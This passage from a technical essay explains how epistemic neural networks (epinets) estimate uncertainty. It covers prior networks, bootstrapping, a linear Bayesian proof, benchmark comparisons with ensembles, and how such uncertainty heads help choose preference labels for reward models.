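The training loss scores one label at a time, but the resulting model can still predict several labels jointly because the learnable part has to cancel the prior network wherever there is data.

This is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose g ignores z and returns v, and the scaled prior network returns p. Averaging the loss on a label y over all values of z gives

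E[ (μ + (v + p) · z − y)² ] = (μ − y)² + |v + p|².

The first term trains the base network as usual. The second is the variance of the output across indices, which is smallest when v = −p. Log-loss has a similar effect because it is convex in the network's outputs, so spreading the outputs around their mean raises the average loss. The algorithm computes the loss for each index and then averages the losses. Scoring the averaged prediction instead would not penalize the spread in the same way.

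For example, if the index has two entries and p = (0.6, −0.8) for a familiar query, the prior network alone gives the reward a standard deviation of 1. If training brings v to (−0.55, 0.75), the sum p + v is (0.05, −0.05) and the standard deviation falls to 0.07. If p = (−0.3, 0.9) for an unfamiliar query and v is still close to zero, the standard deviation stays at about 0.95.

The same formula shows why an epinet fails without a prior network. With p = 0, the loss is smallest at v = 0 and weight decay also pushes v toward 0, so f(x, z) becomes an ordinary network that expresses no epistemic uncertainty.

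*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses an epinet to learn decisions from a fixed dataset, also relies on the learnable part to adapt where data are plentiful and on the prior network to keep predictions cautious where data are scarce. But the loss doesn't guarantee that v stays near zero for unfamiliar inputs. The learnable part generalizes like any other network, so it may also cancel the prior for inputs that only look similar to the training data, which would make the model confident without good reason.

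### Noisy labels and bootstrapped losses

Cancelling the prior network gives the right pattern of uncertainty but can give the wrong amount when labels are noisy. Suppose a model learns one unknown number, with a prior variance of 1, from four measurements, each with a noise variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, the remaining variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5.

Suppose an epinet is trained on the four measurements. Its total index weights are w = v + p, where p has length 1 to match the prior variance. With weight decay also set to match the prior, the part of the loss that depends on w is 4|w|² + |w − p|². It is smallest at w = p/5, where the variance is |w|² = 1/25, a fifth of the correct value. The epinet is overconfident because every index trains on the same four labels, so the spread across indices doesn't account for the noise in them.

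A bootstrapped loss corrects this by giving each index a slightly different version of the data. In the Gaussian version, from the 2020 hypermodel paper, each example i receives a random vector cᵢ of length 1 at the start. When training on index z, the algorithm adds s cᵢ · z to the label, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. cᵢ stays fixed, so the same index always produces the same change to the label. Redrawing cᵢ at every step would average out the changes.

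Adding a random number makes sense for measurements but not for class labels. For these, Osband and colleagues describe a Bernoulli bootstrap, which leaves each example out for a fraction q of indices. Example i counts toward the loss at index z only if

cᵢ · z > Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. The product cᵢ · z is itself a standard Gaussian number, so it falls below this threshold with probability q. With q = 0.5 the threshold is 0, and each index trains on about half of the examples.

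The alternative is to make the prior network stronger. In the example with four measurements, multiplying the prior variance by 5 would give the correct answer of 1/5. But the factor must always be one more than the number of measurements. An input with 99 measurements would need a factor of 100, so no single prior scale would be correct for both inputs.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, make this precise for very large ensembles in linear regression. Let γᵢ be the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction i of the input space, and γ̄ the mean of these ratios. After T examples, an ensemble with prior functions but no bootstrapping has a KL divergence from the exact posterior of at least

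½ Σ ln[ (1 + T γ̄) / (1 + T γᵢ) ],

provided its average prediction is correct. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. With two directions whose ratios are 1 and 9, it is about 0.48 after ten examples. An ensemble that also uses bootstrapping can match the exact posterior.

Their experiments with neural networks agree with the theory. On Neural Testbed problems with fairly uniform noise, bootstrapping did not help an ensemble when they tuned its prior scale for each problem, but it did help when they used the same scale for all problems. When they flipped a quarter of the labels in one class, bootstrapping improved joint predictions but not marginal ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, leaving out half of the examples made an ensemble of ten worse. When they corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, leaving out 10% or 25% of the examples clearly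 improved joint predictions.

Preference labels resemble the corrupted data more than the clean photographs, because raters nearly all agree on some queries and split evenly on others. This is a reason to expect bootstrapping to help, but the evidence is mixed. The hypermodel paper reports better results with unchanged labels in a simulated bandit problem with noisy rewards. The ImageNet and Neural Testbed results for epinets also come from training with the plain loss.

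### Agreement with exact Bayesian regression

Theorem 4 in *Epistemic Neural Networks* shows that for a simple linear problem, the whole procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer. The data follow yᵢ = w* · xᵢ + noise. The noise has variance s², and each unknown weight in w* has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s₀². The epinet is linear too:

f(x, z) = ζ · x + z · (ηx) + s₀ z · (P₀x).

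The vector ζ is the base network, the matrix η is the learnable part, and P₀ is a fixed matrix whose columns are random unit vectors. Training minimizes squared error with the Gaussian bootstrap and weight decay λ = s²/(N s₀²), where N is the number of examples. As the index dimension D grows, the distribution of f(x, z) over z converges to the exact posterior of w* · x.

The proof begins by averaging the loss over z. Write W = η + s₀P₀ for the total index weights. The loss for one example then splits into two parts:

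(ζ · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + |W xᵢ − s cᵢ|².

The first part, together with weight decay, is ridge regression, a standard method whose solution equals the posterior mean. The base network therefore gives the correct average at any index dimension. The second part is a separate regression that fits W to the random vectors cᵢ, while weight decay holds it near s₀P₀. Its solution is

W = ( (1/s) Σ cᵢxᵢᵀ + (1/s₀) P₀ ) Σ̂, with Σ̂ = ( (1/s²) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + (1/s₀²) I )⁻¹,

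where Σ̂ is the exact posterior covariance. (The published proof drops a factor s₀ from the prior term, which makes no difference when s₀ = 1.)

The epinet's covariance is WᵀW, which expands to Σ̂ plus terms containing dot products between different random vectors. Random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so these dot products shrink to zero as D grows.

The example with four measurements is the case where every xᵢ = 1 and s = s₀ = 1. If the labels are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the base network's answer is their sum divided by 5, which is 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires. The index weights are

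W = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + P₀)/5.

If the five vectors are orthogonal, the squared length of their sum is 5, and the variance is 5/25 = 1/5. Bootstrapping contributes 4/25 and the prior network 1/25.

With a finite index dimension, the vectors are only roughly orthogonal. The dot product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√D. In this example, the epinet's variance is therefore centered around 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at D = 8, 0.05 at D = 30 and 0.008 at D = 1,000. More data does not remove this error. With many measurements, its typical size is √(2/D) times the correct variance, or about a quarter of it at D = 30.

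*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) guarantees that a related linear method keeps the variance within a fraction ε of the exact value if the index dimension is at least 16(1 + ε)/ε² times a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of observations. For ε = 0.1, 16(1 + ε)/ε² is 1,760 before multiplying by that factor. Guarantees of this kind are often loose, but the image and video experiments used index dimensions of 5 to 30, far below this bound.

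The paper presents Theorem 4 as a sanity check. The theorem does not cover deep networks, classification losses or small index dimensions. It also assumes that the designer knows the noise and prior variances and uses the Gaussian bootstrap, which the main experiments left out. Unlike the practical version, the theorem's learnable part doesn't feed z into an MLP. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) partly covers deep networks, with a change to ordinary training that makes each ensemble member an exact posterior sample when its network is infinitely wide. No comparable result covers an epinet of ordinary size on a pretrained backbone.

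### Random functions instead of random weights

Hypermodels were the epinet's closest forerunner. A hypermodel takes a random index and returns a complete set of weights for the base network. In the linear version, the weights are a + Bz, where z is the index and the vector a and matrix B are learned. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the linear hypermodel matched ensembles on a bandit problem with many independent options while using 50 to 100 times less computation. On a harder problem with more than 200 related actions, a linear hypermodel with a 30-dimensional index beat ensembles of up to 300 members, and enlarging the ensemble did not eliminate the difference.

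The difficulty is that B is very large, with one row for every weight in the base network and one column for every entry of the index. For a nine-billion-parameter model like the one Asghari and colleagues use, a 30-dimensional index would give B 270 billion numbers. An epinet avoids this by adding the variation to the network's output, so the epinet's size depends on the number of features and outputs rather than the number of weights in the backbone.

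*Epistemic Neural Networks* proves in Theorem 3 that this change from random weights to random functions is a generalization, since an ENN can reproduce any Bayesian neural network but some ENNs have no Bayesian equivalent. To reproduce a Bayesian network, the ENN transforms the index z into weights with the right distribution and runs the base network with them. If a single weight has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the ENN computes it as 3 + 2z.

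The counterexample to the reverse is linear. Let the base network be θ · x, so that every function it can represent equals 0 at x = 0. Let the ENN be

f(x, z) = θ · x + bz, with b ≠ 0.

At x = 0, this ENN outputs bz, which is almost never 0. No choice of θ can produce this output, so no distribution over θ can either.

Theorem 3 depends on holding the base network fixed. Adding an intercept to the base network, giving θ · x + a, turns the counterexample into an ordinary Bayesian neural network with a random a. More generally, one can count z among the weights of a larger network. Dwaracherla and colleagues use this construction to prove that a linear hypermodel can approximate essentially any distribution over functions on a finite set of inputs. Theorem 3 therefore shows that designers need not restrict themselves to random weights in the original network, but experiments are needed to show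 whether an epinet makes better predictions.

### Which settings matter

Osband and colleagues varied the epinet's settings one at a time, first on the Neural Testbed, where the base network trained with the epinet, and then on ImageNet with a frozen ResNet.

| Setting | Neural Testbed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Larger index dimension | Better joint and marginal predictions | Better joint predictions, but not always better marginal ones |
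| Prior scale | Small values favor marginal predictions; very small or very large values harm joint ones | Predictions worsen quickly when the scale is too large |
| Weight decay | Very small or very large values do harm | Little effect; large values help joint predictions and slightly harm marginal ones |
| More hidden layers in the learnable part | Little effect | Worse predictions, perhaps for lack of tuning |
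| Wider prior networks | Better, with diminishing gains | Not varied |
| Indices per training step | Not varied | Little effect |

The gain from a larger index dimension is what we would expect from Theorem 4. The theorem also helps explain why prior scale and weight decay both matter. The prior scale sets how much variation training starts with, and weight decay limits how much of it the learnable part cancels. In the linear case, the correct weight decay is s²/(N s₀²) for a loss averaged over N examples, so a team that keeps adding labels may need to reduce it.

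On ImageNet, dividing the trained model's outputs by a temperature below 1 made its predictions more confident. This also improved results, especially for joint predictions, so training alone had not produced the best balance between confidence and uncertainty.

Engineers usually tune a model on marginal loss, which could lead them to choose the wrong prior scale. On the Neural Testbed, the smallest scales gave the best marginal predictions but too little variation for good joint predictions. To choose the scale well, a team needs to score joint predictions on held-out data, which for preferences requires the repeated labels described earlier.

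## What epinets gain over ensembles

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added an epinet to one trained image classifier and got better joint predictions than from an ensemble of 100 classifiers. The classifier and its epinet together took up less memory than two members of the ensemble. This result is the main evidence for the architecture. The epinet barely changed the classifier's accuracy or marginal log-loss, so an epinet offers little to someone who only wants photographs labeled correctly, but it may help a lot in deciding which labels to buy next.

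Most tests of epinets against ensembles date from 2021 to 2023, and one DeepMind team ran nearly all of them. The tests used ResNets, BERT and small synthetic networks, all tiny by current standards.

### Synthetic problems

The Neural Testbed creates each problem by drawing a random MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units and using it to assign random inputs to one of two classes. Osband and colleagues created 180 problems by combining three input dimensions (2, 10 and 100), four amounts of training data (from 1 to 1,000 examples per dimension) and three levels of label noise, with five random seeds for each combination.

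The epinet had an eight-dimensional index and two hidden layers of 15 units. Its base network had the same shape as the network that produced the labels. With ten-dimensional inputs, the base network has about 3,200 weights and the epinet about 2,300, including its prior networks. The whole model is therefore about 1.7 times as large as one ensemble particle, while the largest ensemble had 100 particles.

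After tuning, all eight kinds of model in the comparison made about equally good marginal predictions. The epinet made much better joint predictions of ten labels than the 100-particle ensemble did.

Part of this advantage comes from the prior networks. The ordinary ensemble had none, and Osband and colleagues note that ensembles need them to do well when data are scarce. A later paper from the same team, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), describes the epinet as matching large ensembles on the testbed with a small fraction of the computation.

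### ImageNet and CIFAR

Osband and colleagues tested epinets on ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers, froze them, and trained a separate epinet for each, with a 30-dimensional index and one hidden layer of 50 units. For comparison, they trained 100 ResNet-50s from different random starting weights and grouped them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

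The ResNets had nearly the same classification error and marginal log-loss with an epinet as without one. Both measures improved faster with a larger ResNet than with a larger ensemble, so one bigger network is a better use of memory for improving marginal predictions. Enlarging the ensemble improved joint log-loss more than enlarging the ResNet did, but the epinets did much better than either. The paper shows these losses in graphs, not tables.

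Osband and colleagues also tested four published methods that estimate uncertainty with a single model, and none matched the epinet. They tuned each method for joint log-loss while keeping its marginal log-loss as good as the published figure.

| Method | How it works | Result on joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO | One network handles several inputs at once and acts like several smaller networks | No gain beyond what its better marginal predictions explain |
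| Dropout | Randomly switches off parts of the network, here over ten passes per image | A noticeable gain, but worse than an ensemble with similar inference cost |
| SNGP | Replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process | Worse than an ensemble of ten, with lower accuracy |
| Heteroscedastic | Learns how noisy the labels are for each input | Close to an ensemble of 100 |

The heteroscedastic result casts some doubt on the claim that this test measures epistemic uncertainty. The method's designers built it to model label noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty, yet it scored almost as well as 100 separate networks. Osband and colleagues observe that the method can be written as a particular form of epinet and leave the connection to future work.

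One likely explanation is that repeated images in a dyadic batch always share a label, so a model scores well if each random draw assigns high probability to one class, regardless of what the randomness was meant to represent. This may also be why lowering the temperature improved joint predictions most. When raters disagree, assigning high probability to one answer is a mistake, so the gain on preference labels could be much smaller.

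The ImageNet comparison also used prior networks in the epinet but not in the ensemble of 100 ResNets, so its result combines the effects of the prior networks and the epinet's architecture. Training even ten ResNets with prior networks would have helped separate these effects.

Osband and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared ResNets with 18 to 110 layers, ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s, and epinets with 20-dimensional indices. The epinets had no particular advantage on marginal predictions but a very large one on joint predictions.

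### What equal compute means

How much cheaper an epinet is than an ensemble depends on which cost one counts. For the largest ImageNet ensemble, the figures are:

| Cost | Ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s | One ResNet-50 with an epinet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 times one ResNet-50 | Less than 2 times |
| Computation per image | 100 times one ResNet-50 | Less than 2 times, with 1,000 index samples |
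| Passes through the training data | 100 × 90 = 9,000 | 90 + 9 = 99 |

The second row depends on how many indices the system draws. Each draw takes about 1.6 million multiplications in the learnable part and about as many in the prior network of the same shape. The small convolutional prior networks do not take the index as an input, so they run only once per image. A thousand draws take about 3.3 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for the ResNet-50. With 10,000 draws, the epinet would need several times as many multiplications as the network it was added to.

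In training, the nine extra passes also take less compute than the ResNet's own, because the algorithm does not compute gradients for the frozen layers. Someone who already has a trained ResNet needs only those nine passes to add the epinet, but would have to train 99 more networks to build the ensemble. The table does not include the compute needed for tuning, which matters because a badly chosen prior scale quickly makes the epinet's predictions worse.

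A ResNet-50 with an epinet uses less compute than two ResNet-50s, so the alternative at equal compute is a single network, which expresses no epistemic uncertainty. This comparison strongly favors the epinet because every particle in the ensemble was a complete network. If the particles are small heads on a shared backbone, adding more of them takes little compute, and most of the epinet's saving disappears.

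### Images unlike the training data

Lu and colleagues tested the epinets trained on ImageNet on three collections of unfamiliar images, without further training. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C applies 16 kinds of corruption to ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. The ensembles had up to 30 ResNet-50s.

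The epinets again had much lower joint log-loss than the other models on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the two collections where Lu and colleagues measured it. Accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10% with or without an epinet. The larger ResNets and their epinets were more accurate than the ensembles, but the comparison was hardly fair because the ensembles consisted entirely of the model that the images were chosen to fool.

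On ImageNet-A, the models' average confidence in the class they chose was between 34% and 42%, and they gave a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images. On ImageNet-O, however, the ResNets and ensembles were more confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones. The epinet did slightly better, but it was not much better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar objects.

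This detection test used only the highest class probability after averaging over the indices. It left out how much the predictions varied between indices, which is the extra information an epinet provides. Wide variation might still have marked an image as unfamiliar, but Lu and colleagues do not report that measurement.

The temperatures that had worked best on ordinary ImageNet images made every model worse on ImageNet-A, and made the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C. A reward model whose confidence was tuned on its preference dataset could have the same problem when a policy starts to write responses unlike those in the dataset.

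Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" to this kind of shift. They suggest that the models need a stronger prior, which designers might provide by adding altered images to the training data.

### From predictions to decisions

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tested whether models with better joint predictions also make better decisions. The agents were variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the total future reward of each available action. An ordinary DQN has one estimate per action, while in the ENN version the estimate also depends on the index z. The agent draws one index at the start of each episode and uses it throughout, always taking the action with the highest estimate under that index.

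To learn from a step in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, the agent minimizes

( f(s, z)ₐ − r − γ max f′(s′, z) )²,

where f(s, z)ₐ is the estimate for action a, f′ is an older copy of the network, the maximum runs over the actions available in s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The same z appears on both sides, so each index learns from its own view of the future. If the indices disagree about a distant reward, they will also disagree about the earlier actions that lead toward it, and some of them will send the agent to find out.

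The first experiment was a bandit problem with 1,000 options, each described by 100 numbers. A random network set the probability that each option would pay out. Averaged over 30 random seeds, the agent with an epinet lost less reward over 50,000 choices than the agents with other ENNs, and it was ahead at every stage of learning.

Performance on the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed, and of −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of marginal predictions. These intervals overstate the precision of the estimates, because the data points come from only six kinds of model, each run with many seeds. The bandit's rewards also came from the same kind of random network as the testbed's labels, so a model suited to one was likely to suit the other.

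The second experiment avoids that overlap by using bsuite, a collection of small, hand-designed tasks that test particular skills of reinforcement learning agents, such as exploration and memory. Agents with better joint predictions on the testbed again performed better, but the quality of marginal predictions was not strongly related to performance.

The epinet did about as well on bsuite as an ensemble with prior networks while using far less computation. Only these two designs consistently solved the large versions of DeepSea, a grid-crossing task like the one described earlier. Ordinary ensembles and dropout performed much like a network with no uncertainty estimate. The prior networks therefore seem to have made exploration possible.

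Reward sizes vary widely across bsuite tasks, so the agents first took random actions for 100 steps and used the results to set the scale of their prior networks. Even with this adjustment, there was some evidence that the epinet was less robust to reward scale than the other designs, which fits its sensitivity to the prior scale in classification.

### An epinet in a recommendation system

Jeon and colleagues tested an epinet on real users of Facebook Reels, a short-video service. The epinet recommended new videos that fewer than 10,000 people had seen. A system that relies on a single estimate may underrate such a video, never show it, and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

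The existing system turned each user and each video into a list of 128 numbers and compared the lists. Jeon and colleagues added an MLP and an epinet with a five-dimensional index on top, and trained both to predict a "watch score". The score is 1 if the user watches at least 20 seconds of a video, finishes a video that lasts 10 to 20 seconds, or finishes a video under 10 seconds more than once. Otherwise, it is 0. They compared the new system with the old one for five days, with about 12 million users in each group.

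New videos received 17% more impressions overall, and the increase was largest for videos that few people had seen. Likes per impression also rose most for these videos. Users finished more of the videos they were shown, regardless of how many people had already watched them. The watch score also improved, but less clearly.

Jeon and colleagues' experiment at Facebook shows that an epinet can run in a very large commercial system, but it does not compare the epinet with an ensemble. They left ensembles out because they estimate that a good one needs about 100 particles, which was not feasible at Facebook's scale. The control group's system also lacked the added MLP, so some of the improvement may have come from better ordinary predictions.

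It is also unclear how much the system learned from its own exploration. Both versions retrained every hour on data pooled from all of Facebook's recommendation sources, and only a tiny part of that data came from the epinet's choices. Jeon and colleagues argue that this part still affected what the system learned, because the data from other sources concerned sufficiently different users.

### Choosing labels for BERT

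Text classification is closer to reward modeling, because both use a small output network on top of a pretrained language model. In their 2022 paper on BERT, Osband and colleagues used an epinet to choose which training examples to label. A priority function scores each unlabeled example, and the algorithm requests labels for those with the highest scores.

Let p(c | x, z) be the probability of class c for input x at index z, and p(c | x) its average over z. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H[p] = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The two priorities that use the index are

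BALD(x) = H[ p(· | x) ] − E_z H[ p(· | x, z) ]

variance(x) = Σ_c E_z ( p(c | x, z) − p(c | x) )².

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Its first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and its second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the correct index. The difference is the information we expect the label to provide about the index. The variance priority directly measures how much the probabilities vary with z.

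Osband and colleagues compared these with two older priorities that ignore the index. One is the entropy of the average prediction. The other, called margin, is the second-highest class probability minus the highest, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the top two classes are tied. For the condolence notes and the tax question described earlier, the four priorities give these scores:

| Priority | Condolence notes (0.5 at every index) | Tax question (0.95 at half the indices, 0.05 at the rest) |
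|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Margin | 0 | 0 |
| BALD | 0 | 0.49 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.405 |

Entropy and margin give both queries the highest possible score, while BALD and variance rank the tax question higher. With two classes and a small spread across indices, BALD is approximately Var[p] / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is the average probability of one class, and the variance priority is exactly 2 Var[p]. The two are nearly equal when p̄ is 0.5, but when p̄ is 0.9, BALD is almost three times the variance priority.

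The experiment used the eight classification tasks in GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tests. In the largest, MNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At each training step, the algorithm drew 40 candidate examples, picked the four with the highest priority, obtained any labels it did not already have, and trained BERT and the epinet on those four examples with ten index samples.

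The baseline was ordinary BERT trained on random subsets of 1% to 100% of the data. Osband and colleagues tuned it separately for each subset and chose the best stopping point afterward, an advantage the methods that selected which examples to label did not have.

Averaged over the tasks, BERT with an epinet needed about half as many labels to match the baseline trained on all the data, and it reached higher final accuracy. The BALD and variance priorities gave nearly identical results. On MNLI, ordinary BERT with the entropy or margin priority learned quickly at first in some runs but then leveled off, and it never reached the baseline.

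Two further runs show that the saving came from choosing the examples. An epinet with randomly selected examples did not match the baseline on MNLI or on many other tasks. When Osband and colleagues added an epinet to the baseline, with the same random subsets and careful tuning, its accuracy on MNLI did not change.

The epinet also beat the baseline on MNLI with the entropy or margin priority, though it did better with variance, which is closely related to BALD. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has little label noise, so examples that look ambiguous are usually ones the model hasn't learned yet. Preference data is much noisier, so entropy and margin should be less reliable for it.

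Ensembles and dropout also substantially reduced the number of labels needed. The best ensemble had ten particles, and one with 30 did no better, perhaps because each training step used only ten index samples. Dropout worked reliably at only one of the five rates tested. The epinet did better than both on MNLI, but the paper's overall conclusion is only that the epinet at least matches earlier methods.

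The paper also states that ensembles and dropout require much greater computing resources than the epinet, but it gives no figures, and the claim is doubtful for ensembles. It describes every design as branching from BERT's last hidden layer, and the ensemble gained nothing from using MLPs instead of linear heads. That layer has 768 entries, so ten linear heads for MNLI's three classes would have about 23,000 weights, compared with about 43,000 in the epinet's learnable part. The ensemble would require more resources only if each particle were a complete copy of BERT.

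### Evidence from other groups

*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, from Comenius University in Bratislava, found much smaller gains in December 2025. It used BERT models for Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish to classify reviews and comments by sentiment. The researchers combined several ways of choosing examples with clustering (grouping similar texts) and with schedules for how many examples to use in each pass. They ran every combination three times.

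They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Averaged over all combinations, models with an epinet improved on the baseline's F1 score by 2.39% using 87.6% of the labels, while models without one improved on it by 1.89% using 90.7%. This difference is only a rough guide to what the epinet added, because BALD and variance require an epinet, so the two averages cover different mixtures of methods.

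When the researchers changed one component at a time, adding the epinet gave an F1 score of 91.14 in Turkish with 97.5% of the labels, and 79.22 in Icelandic with 93.4%. Ordinary training scored 91.06 and 77.89. The choice of priority made little difference, with average improvements of 2.32% for BALD, 2.28% for entropy and 2.26% for variance. In every language, the best result also depended on clustering and a schedule.

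The sentiment experiment's design made it hard to save half the labels. In its standard form, the method could label up to 75% of the remaining examples in each pass through the data, so it might have labeled about 94% of them after two passes. The BERT experiment on GLUE, by contrast, picked four examples at a time. The sentiment results show that an epinet does not automatically produce large savings, but they do not contradict the GLUE result.

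The epinet's clearest failure outside DeepMind is in the grid experiment by Muhammad and Lahlou described earlier, where it needed a modified prior network to succeed. Some general comparisons of uncertainty methods omit the epinet, including *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025), which tests eight kinds of model, among them ensembles of 15 networks.

*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose which batches of data to label in order to measure a model's performance accurately, for example on patients whom doctors have never screened. Its method simulates the labels each batch might return and picks the batch expected to leave the least uncertainty. The method can use an ENN, although the main experiments used Gaussian processes and ensembles. The paper reports that methods which estimate uncertainty well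 at one point in time often struggle to keep those estimates accurate as more labels arrive, a problem that applies to both ensembles and epinets. The ImageNet and CIFAR tests scored each epinet only once, after training, so they could not have detected this problem.

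## Giving a reward model an uncertainty head

An ENN reward model replaces the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x with r(x, y | z), the reward under index z. Only the model's head has to depend on z.

### Training on comparisons

Dwaracherla and colleagues train such a head with the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the index:

loss = E_z [ Σ −ln σ( r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z) ) ] + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖.

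The sum runs over the labeled comparisons, and E_z is the average over the reference distribution. The vector θ contains the heads' weights, and θ₀ contains their random starting values, so the last term pulls each head toward its starting values.

Both rewards in a comparison use the same index z, because each index stands for one complete reward function and a rater's choice is evidence about the difference between two rewards under that function. If the two responses had separate indices, the loss would also penalize disagreement between indices about the level of each score. Training would then make the indices agree on every score, and the model would look confident about comparisons nobody had labeled.

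### Constants that cancel

A Bradley–Terry probability stays the same if both rewards rise by the same amount, a property that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls invariance to additive shifts. This is harmless in an ordinary reward model, but in an ENN the shift can differ for each index z. Replacing r(x, y | z) with r(x, y | z) + b(z) changes no comparison, so preference data cannot determine b(z). The shift can also depend on the prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

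Although b(z) cancels in every comparison, it can greatly inflate the variance of a single score. The variance of the difference between rewards r and r′ is

Var[ r − r′ ] = Var[ r ] + Var[ r′ ] − 2 Cov[ r, r′ ].

A shift shared by both scores and independent of everything else adds the same amount to each variance and to the covariance, so it cancels in the variance of the difference between the scores. Examining each score separately leaves out the covariance.

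Suppose a reward model has four heads and must score two birthday toasts and two answers to a tax question:

| | Toast 1 | Toast 2 | Difference | Tax answer 1 | Tax answer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Head 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Head 4 | −3 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

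The covariance is 5 for the toasts and −1 for the tax answers, so the variance of the score difference is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 for the toasts and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the tax answers. The toasts' scores vary much more across heads, but every head gives the first toast a 0.73 probability of winning, so the model has no epistemic uncertainty about that choice. For the tax answers, half the heads give a probability of 0.88 and half give 0.12. A team that bought labels for the responses with the most variable scores would spend its money on the toasts.

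Random starting weights give each head an offset of this kind, and a penalty that pulls the weights toward their starting values helps preserve it. The safest remedy is to measure uncertainty on reward differences, or on the choice probabilities computed from them. Thompson sampling also avoids the problem when it ranks responses to one prompt under the same index, because the offset adds the same amount to each reward.

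*RewardUQ* takes another route. It builds an interval around each single score and combines the two intervals to get bounds on the choice probability. Without further precautions, intervals of one standard deviation either way would put the first toast's probability anywhere from below 0.05 to above 0.99. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a centering penalty to the loss of its ensembles, proportional to

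( r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected) )²,

and describes this as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. For the toasts, complete centering would give every head scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the spread would disappear. Centering also repairs the intervals. When one reward is always the negative of the other, the standard deviation of the difference equals the sum of the two standard deviations, which is what the interval method assumes.

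When a prompt has more than two responses, the centering penalty slightly shrinks real differences between rewards as well as removing meaningless shifts. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have pair sums of 1, 0 and −1, so they still incur a penalty. Only three rewards of zero would avoid it. The penalty's weight therefore has to stay small.

### An early failure with reward-model ensembles

Reward-model ensembles did not look promising at first. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from copies of a 417-million-parameter language model. They gave each copy a new random final layer, then fine-tuned all of the copy's weights on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They also bootstrapped the data, so that each copy left out about half of the comparisons in every pass.

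To test whether the ensemble could pick useful comparisons to label, they repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one chosen by a selection rule, up to 4,096 labels. One rule chose the comparison whose choice probability varied most across the ensemble, another used Thompson sampling, and a third chose the comparison with a predicted probability nearest 0.5. Over five random seeds, none of the three rules significantly beat choosing at random.

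They then tested the uncertainty estimates directly. A reward model trained on all the human labels served as an artificial rater, so the true choice probabilities were known. For each comparison, they calculated the variance across the ensemble and the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probabilities. The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, but even the higher figure means that variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models did slightly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

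Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. On this account, fine-tuning needs fewer labels because each copy stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the copies too similar to form a useful ensemble. They suggest pretraining several smaller models, or using linear hypermodels to imitate ensembles of thousands of models.

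The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the ensembles of heads that later reduced the number of labels needed have even more in common. Dwaracherla and colleagues' heads all take the same embedding from the same frozen backbone as input. However, their training keeps the heads different by regularizing each one toward its own initial weights. Gleave and Irving's ensemble had neither this regularization nor prior networks.

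The later experiments also had more comparisons to choose from. Gleave and Irving picked one of 16 existing comparisons, and they acknowledge that this may understate the benefit of active selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues had 100 candidate responses to a prompt, which gave them 4,950 possible pairs. The summary task also left little room for improvement. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human label only about 62% of the time, even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons.

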